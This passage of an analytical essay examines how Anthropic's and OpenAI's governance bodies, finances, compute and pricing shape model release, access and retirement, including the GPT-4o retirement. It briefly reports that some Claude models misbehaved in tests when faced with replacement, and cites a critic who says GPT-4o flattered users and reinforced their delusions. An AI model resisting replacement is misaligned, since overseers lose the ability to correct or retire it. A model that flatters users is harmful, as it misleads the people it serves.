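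- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The company's charter contains the first of these rules and shields directors who obey it from any liability.

Under these rules, the two companies' boards would have to decide differently in the earlier example, where a board can launch a model today or give up $6 billion in sales by waiting three months while software makers protect hospitals. Anthropic's directors could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's would have to ignore the lost sales because an attack on hospitals is plainly a security issue. OpenAI's directors could still launch immediately if they believed that this would do humanity more good than waiting, but the committee could stop them.

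The attorneys general gave the committee the power to block a release on safety grounds, but not to order one. They left decisions about access to the board. If OpenAI decided to keep a model for its own research, only the company's directors could reverse the decision, though the Foundation could replace them.

The veto may also be less independent than it looks. In spring 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have been vetoing their own board's decisions. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively.

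### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Critics usually worry that bodies like the Trust and the Foundation will do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI raise money from people who want a profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of it to sacrifice.
2. Guardians choose their own successors, so they answer to nobody but themselves.
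3. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for achieving it.
4. Guardians with neither accountability nor incentives may therefore hurt investors and also set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

They know of only one earlier company that gave guardians power over investors in this way. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, while the independent directors looked after the social mission and the brand's integrity.

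For two decades, the two sides kept their quarrels private. Then, in July 2021, the directors had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they objected to sales in the West Bank and other territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the territories probably meant ending them in Israel too. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing results at about the same time.

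In June 2022, after the directors had tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it there under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company in 2025. The new owner imposed a term limit that removed the board's chair and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned. They are challenging the changes in court.

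Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors endangered the investors' whole stake, Altman stayed, and several of the people most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter are not reassured by the examples of the Hershey chocolate company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which have long had charitable owners. Those charities need the profits for their work, so they want much the same thing as other investors, whereas OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop the company from doing something lucrative.

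A single company with guardians may also achieve little by holding back, because rivals without them can take up whatever it abandons, and its engineers can continue the work elsewhere. For example, if a board refused to release a model because its safeguards were weak, and the engineers left to build an equally capable one with no safeguards, investors would lose money and the public would be in more danger than before.

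Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which stockholders could dismiss the guardians. They wrote in May 2026, before the founders received their special share, and based their case on the assumption that investors can use that power. If the founders and employees now control it, investors have less protection than Fried and Reiter assumed.

Fried and Reiter are right that a guardian can fail by acting as well as by failing to act, but their evidence that this is likely is weaker. It consists of two failures among three companies, and Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. At Ben & Jerry's, the licensee was already selling ice cream in the territories before the announcement and would probably have continued without it, so the directors' cause lost less than "the opposite of their mission" suggests. The directors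 also say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory that a Vermont town depended on.

In both failures, the guardians had more formal authority than practical control. Unilever still controlled the money at Ben & Jerry's and could settle with the licensee without the directors' approval. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff. An investor may conclude that guardians should have less authority, but someone who cares more about the mission could equally conclude that they need more support, such as a public official who backs them or staff who know in advance when the board may stop a launch.

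### Too weak to resist

The more common criticism is that guardians will let profit override the mission. They need investors' money to train the next model, and they depend on founders they cannot easily replace. Employees paid in stock are a further difficulty. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls them "superstakeholders" because they may care more about profit than about the mission. Anthropic's staff also own stock, so their role in overruling the Trust could make it harder for the trustees to insist on an expensive delay.

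*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this criticism of the Trust before the share sale. It pointed out that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. It listed the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders as able to enforce the Trust's terms, but did not include the public.

Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership gives this some support. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, founded an AI alignment research centre. By October 2026, the chair was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the other members were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are well qualified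 to judge whether a board is competent, but they may be less able to tell whether a test of a new model has missed something, and would then have to rely on the company's own experts.

How much power the mission's guardians should have depends on the decision. They need a strong power to halt a launch, because a company cannot always undo a mistaken launch, whereas it can end a mistaken delay. A time limit on each halt would keep them from using that power to withhold a model indefinitely.

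### Whether the leaders' convictions matter more

Arguably, these structures matter less than the people at the top. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 although nothing in the Trust's powers obliged it to. Executives willing to lose money for safety can usually do so, and a board will struggle to force caution on executives who are not, as OpenAI's directors discovered. The founders' share puts this view into practice. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while the share lasts, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone.

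But convictions change, sometimes under the pressure they are supposed to resist. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that Anthropic had relaxed its policy of pausing work on models it could classify as dangerous. The same founders were in charge before and after the change, but the company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

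Elon Musk's xAI shows that a legal form may matter little once a founder loses interest in it. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation can veto a change to the company's public benefit, and two attorneys general can object.

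Leaders' own conviction probably protects the mission better in the short run, since they make hundreds of decisions that no trustee will see. Governance structure matters more over twenty years, because leaders change. The people who negotiated the Ben & Jerry's agreement in 2000 could not have known who would be on its board in 2021, and nobody knows who will control Anthropic's or OpenAI's models in 2046.

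### Access, safety and the public's voice

| Body | What it could do about a release | What its mandate favours | The public's voice in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose directors who would order or delay it | Neither | None |
| Anthropic's founders | Choose three directors, and overrule the Trust with employees' help | No stated mandate as holders of the share | Almost none |
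| Anthropic's employees | Help to overrule the Trust | No stated mandate | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | Replace the company's directors | Humanity's benefit, which could mean either | None directly |
| Safety and Security Committee | Halt it | Safety | None directly |
| Attorneys general | Intervene if OpenAI breaks their conditions | The mission, with special rules for safety | Voters in two states elect them |

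The Trust has the same purposes as the company, so its trustees may weigh the mission, stockholders' money and everyone else's interests as they see fit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says trustees should be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. When it appointed a trustee in January 2026, Anthropic said the Trust's advice covers how to maximise AI's benefits and reduce its risks. A trustee could cite that description to support either wide release or a long delay.

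OpenAI's charter comes closest to mentioning access. It says that the company "may" support efforts to develop and distribute AI and its benefits safely. This allows the company to support such efforts but does not require it to, so a person without access could not use the charter to demand it.

Members of the public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, but their votes normally change nothing. However, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The public also has an indirect financial interest, because Anthropic has put 846.8 million nonvoting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. These shares could provide a great deal of money to the people the fund is meant to help, but would not give them any say over Anthropic's models.

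The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the only elected officials in the table. Their role in 2025 shows that this can matter, since OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after they became involved. But they answer only to voters in their own states, while the mission they supervise concerns all of humanity. Anthropic did not begin as a charity, and its Trust has no comparable public supervisor.

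Letting outsiders nominate some of the trustees would be a modest change. One of the Trust's five seats was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November. Hospitals, or researchers who had been refused access to a model, could nominate someone for it, and the trustees would still be free to reject the nominee.

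## How revenue, computing costs and competition shape release decisions

Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can outvote investors, but both companies still need money to build their next models. Both spend heavily on compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run models and the data centres that house them. The need for revenue usually gives a company reason to release a model quickly, but a shortage of chips can lead it to keep the model for itself.

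The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale is the best evidence on how these pressures work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's share sale is now expected next year. Outsiders cannot make the same calculations for OpenAI until it publishes a prospectus.

### Selling the newest model

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the first half of the year, about 80% of revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If a rival releases a better model, a business whose software works with several models can switch within days.

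Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Still, customers were not leaving in large numbers, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

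Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than its customers have promised to pay. By the start of November, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments are spread over up to two decades. In June, customers' contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion in future sales. Anthropic must make minimum payments to many of its suppliers no matter how little its customers buy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that missing some obligations could put the company in default on others and endanger its supply of compute.

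These commitments make it very expensive to withhold models for years, but a delay of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would have covered two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without any revenue, although those expenses will grow. The main danger in a three-month delay is that customers will switch to a rival and not come back. That is a legitimate business worry, but it is a weaker excuse for a risky release than insolvency would be.

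Anthropic's financial commitments may benefit people who want access to its models, because a company that has to find tens of billions of dollars a year cannot keep all its good models to itself. Alphabet, which earns a great deal from advertising, could afford to withhold a model for longer.

### Keeping a model for research

A chip cannot serve customers and train a new model at the same time. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Its revenue over the same months was $16.28 billion, nearly seven times what it spent on computing to serve customers. Moving chips from research to serving customers would therefore have been quite profitable, if enough customers were waiting. Anthropic's decision to keep so many chips for research suggests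 it expects future models to earn even more.

A model that is good at AI research makes this choice harder. Suppose a company could earn $4 billion a month by using a block of chips to sell its new model. If it instead gave the chips and the model to its researchers for two months, it would lose $8 billion in sales. The next model would earn an extra $6 billion for every month that it was ahead of rivals.

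| Time saved on the next model | Gain from finishing early | Sales lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $6 billion | $8 billion | Sell the model now |
| Two months | $12 billion | $8 billion | Keep it for research |

The figures are invented, and a model that is better at research would probably also sell for more. But they show how a company could stop selling its best model for purely commercial reasons, even if it had no safety concerns.

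Anthropic may be approaching that point. It told investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

The risk that rivals will copy a model by distillation is another reason to withhold it. But secrecy doesn't preserve a model's value for long, because rivals also improve by themselves. Raschka's measurements suggest that a freely downloadable model of the same quality will appear about three months after a closed one. If so, a company that waits three months to sell its model will have little left to charge for. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to keep a model that is very useful for research, but the company should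 sell any other model quickly.

A company can also serve customers and still keep chips for its researchers, either by selling only a distilled version or by charging so much for the large model that the researchers keep most of the chips.

### Price, usage limits and free use

Even when a model is on general release, its price determines who can use it in practice. Suppose the programmer in Lagos has an AI agent that reads five million tokens and writes half a million each working day. At Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 and $40 per million, that costs $60 a day, or $1,200 over a month of twenty working days. A competitor in San Francisco who charges $150 an hour earns that in eight hours, while the programmer in Lagos needs eighty if she charges $15. The same work would cost her $300 on Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's launch prices. The cheaper Chinese model may therefore do more to give her access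 than the general release of the best American one.

Large customers often pay less than she does. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a guaranteed minimum spend. By September, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Bulk discounts are common, and they help Anthropic match its income to its fixed costs. But they also make the firms most able to pay full price the least likely to do so, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to offer access on fair terms.

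AI companies may have to limit usage when chips are short. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its need for compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion renting chips at short notice, which cost much more than booking them years ahead and contributed to its operating loss of $567 million. The extra chips let it serve more customers or do more research. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that delays in building data centres could force it to limit usage. Anthropic may not fully control that decision, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its chips but also compete with it. It warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

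Free use avoids the problem of price, but the company decides which model free users get and how many questions they can ask. A free allowance on the best model might cost less than people expect. Suppose each question takes 2,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. At Fable 5.2's list prices, one exchange costs 5.6 cents, so ten exchanges a day for thirty days would cost $16.80 per person. For 100 million people, that is $1.68 billion a month. But the company's costs are much lower than its prices. In the first half of 2026, the computing that served Anthropic's customers cost about 15% of its revenue. If the same share applied here, the allowance would cost about $250 million a month, or $3 billion a year. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic spent more than that on marketing in six months.

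This rough estimate covers only short questions, and it leaves out the sales the company would lose if free users took up chips that paying customers wanted. One month of the programmer's work costs as much as seventy people's free allowances. A company could afford to let a very large number of people ask its best model short questions for free, but not to let them all use it for work like the programmer's.

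### What Anthropic told investors about its mission

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the company's roughly 300-page prospectus. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, that the company's success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anyone who buys the shares has therefore been warned that competition could weaken the company's safety work.

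Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus makes Anthropic sound too much like a normal company and understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A clearer warning would have left investors less reason to complain if Anthropic later gave up billions of dollars to delay a model.

Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Kreps, the Cornell professor, worries that people in Silicon Valley are so sure their work is good for humanity that they may not ask how to measure the benefit. Ortutay also recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not binding, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it. Anthropic's purpose, by contrast, is in its charter, though that may bind its directors only loosely.

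Investors do not seem to have expected the mission to cost them much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company later sold them at $83. Buyers may have thought that the mission would help the business, or that Anthropic would not sacrifice much profit for it. They may also have expected such fast growth that a few expensive delays wouldn't matter. They and many Anthropic employees now own shares whose price reflects an expectation that the company will be very profitable.

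Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harms to other people only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else. It would describe, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

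Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five headings, one of which is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work." This is an unusually direct statement by a frontier developer that it owes the public something, but the duty it acknowledges is to provide information, which a company could do even for a model it never intends to release.

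### Whether a safety mission requires selling at the frontier

The case that Anthropic's founders made for leading in technology and sales as well as safety can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers need the strongest models in order to study the dangers of the strongest models.
2. Governments and other developers pay most attention to companies at the frontier.
3. Frontier models cost so much that a company can pay for them only by selling them.
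4. So a company that wants to make AI safe has to build frontier models and sell them.

The first premise is only partly true, because outsiders can also study a model if its developer gives them access, as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have done. But the developer can refuse, and outsiders can't decide how it trains the model. The second premise is plausible, because officials in Europe spent months asking for Mythos and would not have done that for a model two years behind.

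The third premise shows only that a company has to sell good models, not that it has to sell its newest model immediately. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a company can wait. For nearly the whole second quarter of 2026, most customers could not buy Anthropic's strongest model, first because of Glasswing and then because of the government's suspension of Fable 5. Yet revenue more than doubled, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, but withholding it did not leave the company short of money.

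Anthropic could wait without serious commercial harm because its older models were selling well and its new one was ahead of the trend. A company that needed its new model just to match its rivals would lose far more customers by waiting, and would protect fewer people, since attackers could already use the rivals' models. A delay therefore often loses a company the least revenue when it does the most good, so safety and sales conflict less than they first appear to.

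This reasoning also partly supports Anthropic's February 2026 decision to no longer pause work on a dangerous model once a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic's best argument is that pausing alone would then give customers and influence to less careful companies without making the technology safer.

The new policy's weakness is that its exception may nearly always apply. The leading companies overtake each other every few months, so each can usually point to a rival with a comparable model. If they all adopted Anthropic's rule, it might never require any of them to pause, even if every company would prefer that they all did. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition makes pausing difficult, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause without having promised to.

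On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

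If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's core plan, the prospectus largely supports the charge that the company is racing. Anthropic can answer that refusing to race would only change who wins. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will accept the other measures in the "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry does. That is reasonable if Anthropic works hard for such an agreement, but otherwise the need for one becomes a permanent excuse. An agreement would be difficult to reach, not least because chatbot subscribers are already suing the leading companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

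The critics' complaint also differs from that of people who want access. A company that stopped racing would have fewer new models to share, so someone who wants the strongest possible model next year should hope Anthropic ignores the statement. Both groups could still support the AI Futures Project's proposal to release a model before using it for AI research.

### Decisions that cost the companies something

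A decision is good evidence of a mission only if a company without one would probably have decided differently. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be led by its mission or by profit. She believes a mission-led company would have had a 90% chance of restricting Mythos Preview, and a profit-led company a 60% chance, because the restriction brought publicity and lowered the risk of lawsuits. Learning of the restriction should raise her estimate that Anthropic is mission-led only slightly, from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

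| Decision | Commercial reasons for it | What it cost | Evidence of a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Publicity, fewer lawsuits, scarce chips | About two months of wider sales | Some |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Trust of staff and some customers | Federal business and a long legal fight | Strong |
| Anthropic gives stock to its Public Benefit Fund | Goodwill, recruitment | Shares worth about $70 billion | Strong |
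| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Avoiding an accident | Time, while rivals continued | Some |
| Anthropic lowers its prices | Keeping customers | Part of the $600 million | None |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Keeping up with rivals | Little, apart from criticism | Counts against it |

The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of Anthropic refusing a powerful customer. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, since that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic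 has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however it ends. If the observer thinks a mission-led company would have had a 60% chance of refusing and a profit-led one a 10% chance, the same calculation raises her probability that Anthropic is mission-led from 50% to 86%.

Even so, this evidence has little bearing on access. In that dispute Anthropic accepted a large loss to limit how a customer used its models, not to bring them to people who lacked them. The gift of stock is a sacrifice by the other stockholders, but it shares the proceeds of AI and leaves Anthropic free to decide who uses its models. OpenAI's pause concerned the safety of training, and the company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

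Giving away usage has cost Anthropic much less. Its $100 million in credits for the Glasswing partners equals about 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue. The credits probably cost Anthropic far less than $100 million to provide, because it counts them at the price it charges rather than at its computing cost.

Stronger evidence would be a decision to provide access that a profit-led company would refuse. A developer might keep its best model on general release even after calculating that it would earn more by using all its chips for research. It might give small customers in poor countries the same discounts its largest customers get. It could also charge hospitals only the computing cost of its strongest model, and continue to do so after competitors cut their prices and its investors began to complain.

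## What customers are owed when a model is changed or retired

A hospital that gets a strong model cheaply will build its work around it, and the developer can then harm the hospital by taking the model away. A duty to maintain a model, unlike a duty to release one, therefore depends on what the developer has led its existing customers to expect, rather than on who contributed to AI or how much good wide access would do.

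### What the contracts promise

Individuals usually subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude on standard terms they cannot negotiate. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside most of Europe, OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues its services. It doesn't specify how much notice. By "services" it means products such as ChatGPT, so it can argue that removing one model from ChatGPT doesn't count as discontinuing a service.

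Anthropic promises individuals less. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows it to stop a service "at any time without notice to you", although the company says it will try to give reasonable warning. Anthropic also does not guarantee that any particular subscription feature will stay available.

Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI must deliver its services for the whole term the customer bought, and can normally end the contract early only if the customer breaches it or becomes insolvent. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The clause on updates was still in force in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The right to leave may be worth little to a large customer that has committed to a minimum spend because, on one reading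 of the agreement, the customer must immediately pay the rest of that minimum unless OpenAI was in breach.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can end a business contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It can suspend service immediately if providing the service would become materially more expensive or if the law forbids it, as when the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

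OpenAI warrants to businesses that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Anthropic offers its services "as available" and does not promise that they will run without interruption. A bank that spends $10 million a year can try to negotiate a guaranteed level of service, but a freelance programmer lacks the bargaining power to do so.

Neither company would owe much for breaking its promises. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits an individual's damages to the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees, and Anthropic limits them to the greater of $100 or six months' fees. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Both companies generally limit a business customer's damages to twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits.

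The clinic in the earlier example spent four months checking its appointment software against a model called Larch 4. Suppose it paid $500 a month for the model and would have to spend $80,000 in staff time to repeat the checks. A contract like these would limit the damages it could recover to $6,000, and it would recover nothing if the developer had given the agreed notice before retiring the model.

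### How much notice developers get

The companies make more useful promises in their retirement policies for the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. It may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it may retire any model sooner if safety or the law requires it.

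Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so a developer who adopted Fable 5.2 at launch can expect to keep it until at least November 2027. Customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google may face different dates, because those companies can set their own schedules.

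Unlike a promise to benefit humanity, a notice period is easy to check.

| Model | Notice given | Retirement date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5, in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o, in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
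| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for some models in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for the five retirements it announced in 2026, barely more than its minimum. OpenAI gave developers half of its standard six months' notice for GPT-4o. One developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company was shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "without required notice". The complaint seems justified unless OpenAI counts these models as specialised variants or had a safety or legal reason that it did not give when it listed the dates.

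### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and many people came to like its warm, agreeable manner. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and some had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman assured users that they would get ample notice before any later retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

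On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

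Fortune (2026) put that 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

The retirement brought new protests. Fortune reported that users found GPT-5.2 a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that any model could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Terre, a critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, saw this attachment as evidence against the model. He argued that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o especially prone to flattering users,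 mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions.

Organisations got more time than individuals. Business and university customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 91 days' notice for developers before the withdrawal of chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version updated to match the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept other versions of GPT-4o in the API after February.

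This difference is partly justified, because individuals usually have no software to rewrite and subscribers had had about six months since the first removal to get used to other models. But Altman had promised them ample notice, and fifteen days was too short for people who OpenAI itself said had needed more time to move.

A company can also change a model without retiring it, and notice of a retirement date does not tell customers about such changes. A subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that OpenAI had heavily restricted GPT-4o while still offering it under the same name. Customers need to know when a model's behaviour or safeguards change substantially, so they can tell whether a new problem comes from the model or from their own work.

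### What Anthropic preserves

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for models it used significantly inside the company from then on, even if it never released them. It also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to keep a record of the answers.

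Anthropic gave several reasons for the programme. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when faced with replacement. Anthropic's most speculative reason was that the models might have interests of their own. The programme has already brought customers one small benefit. A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced a request for more support for users attached to a model about to be retired, and Anthropic published a page of advice for them.

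Preserving a model's weights is cheap because they are only files, but people can't use the model unless the company loads them onto expensive chips, keeps those chips ready for requests and maintains the surrounding software. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of this grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, asked why preservation is important. For customers, its main value is that Anthropic could bring a model back later. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to keep some form of access. The commitments also last only as long as Anthropic exists, and customers might need the weights most if it went bankrupt.

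In February 2026, Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it had retired on 5 January. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app, and that developers can apply for API access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. The company made no such commitment for other models, and says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

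### The argument from reliance

The companies' contracts and policies settle what they have agreed to do. Customers may be owed more than that because the companies encouraged them to depend on their models:

1. Whoever knowingly invites others to depend on something ought to take reasonable steps to protect them from loss when withdrawing it.
2. Developers invite customers to depend on particular models.
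3. Some customers lose a good deal when a developer withdraws a model.
4. So the developer ought to take reasonable steps to protect those customers.

The first premise applies Scanlon's view that a landlord who never promised to renew a lease still owes his tenant early warning that it will end. Likewise, a developer that has promised nothing may owe its customers time to switch to another model, but not continued access to the old one.

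The second premise is more convincing for developers than for subscribers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell dated versions of their models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that a developer's software won't start behaving differently whenever a new version comes out. OpenAI's business agreement expressly lets customers build its models into their own products. A ChatGPT subscriber buys an app whose available models change over time. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o because subscribers asked for it, so the company could hardly deny knowing that some of them depended on the model.

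Some customers lose more than others when a model is retired. Many developers can switch models by changing a line of code and running a few tests. But on OpenAI's forum, one developer feared that retiring an image model would break a game's visual identity, and another asked OpenAI to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter". A third person was looking for archived outputs from an old version of GPT-3.5. A better model does not help these people much, because they need the same results as before.

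The duty concerns losses that the company could have prevented at a reasonable cost, such as the $80,000 of checks that the clinic has to repeat in a hurry. A developer could argue that such customers still gained overall from using the model for a year or two. They may have, but the company still owes them this duty, just as a landlord still has duties to the tenant who has had the use of her flat.

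### Cost, unsafe models and fair warning

The usual objection to keeping an old model running is that it takes up chips and staff time that could go to a new one. This is a good reason not to keep every model running at the normal price, but customers who need an old model could pay more for it. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. If keeping a model running cost at least $60,000 a month and only thirty customers wanted it, each would have to pay at least $2,000 a month, and most would probably rather switch. If a model had 100,000 devoted subscribers paying $20 a month, they would bring in $2 million a month, although OpenAI would earn much of that anyway if they stayed for its newer models.

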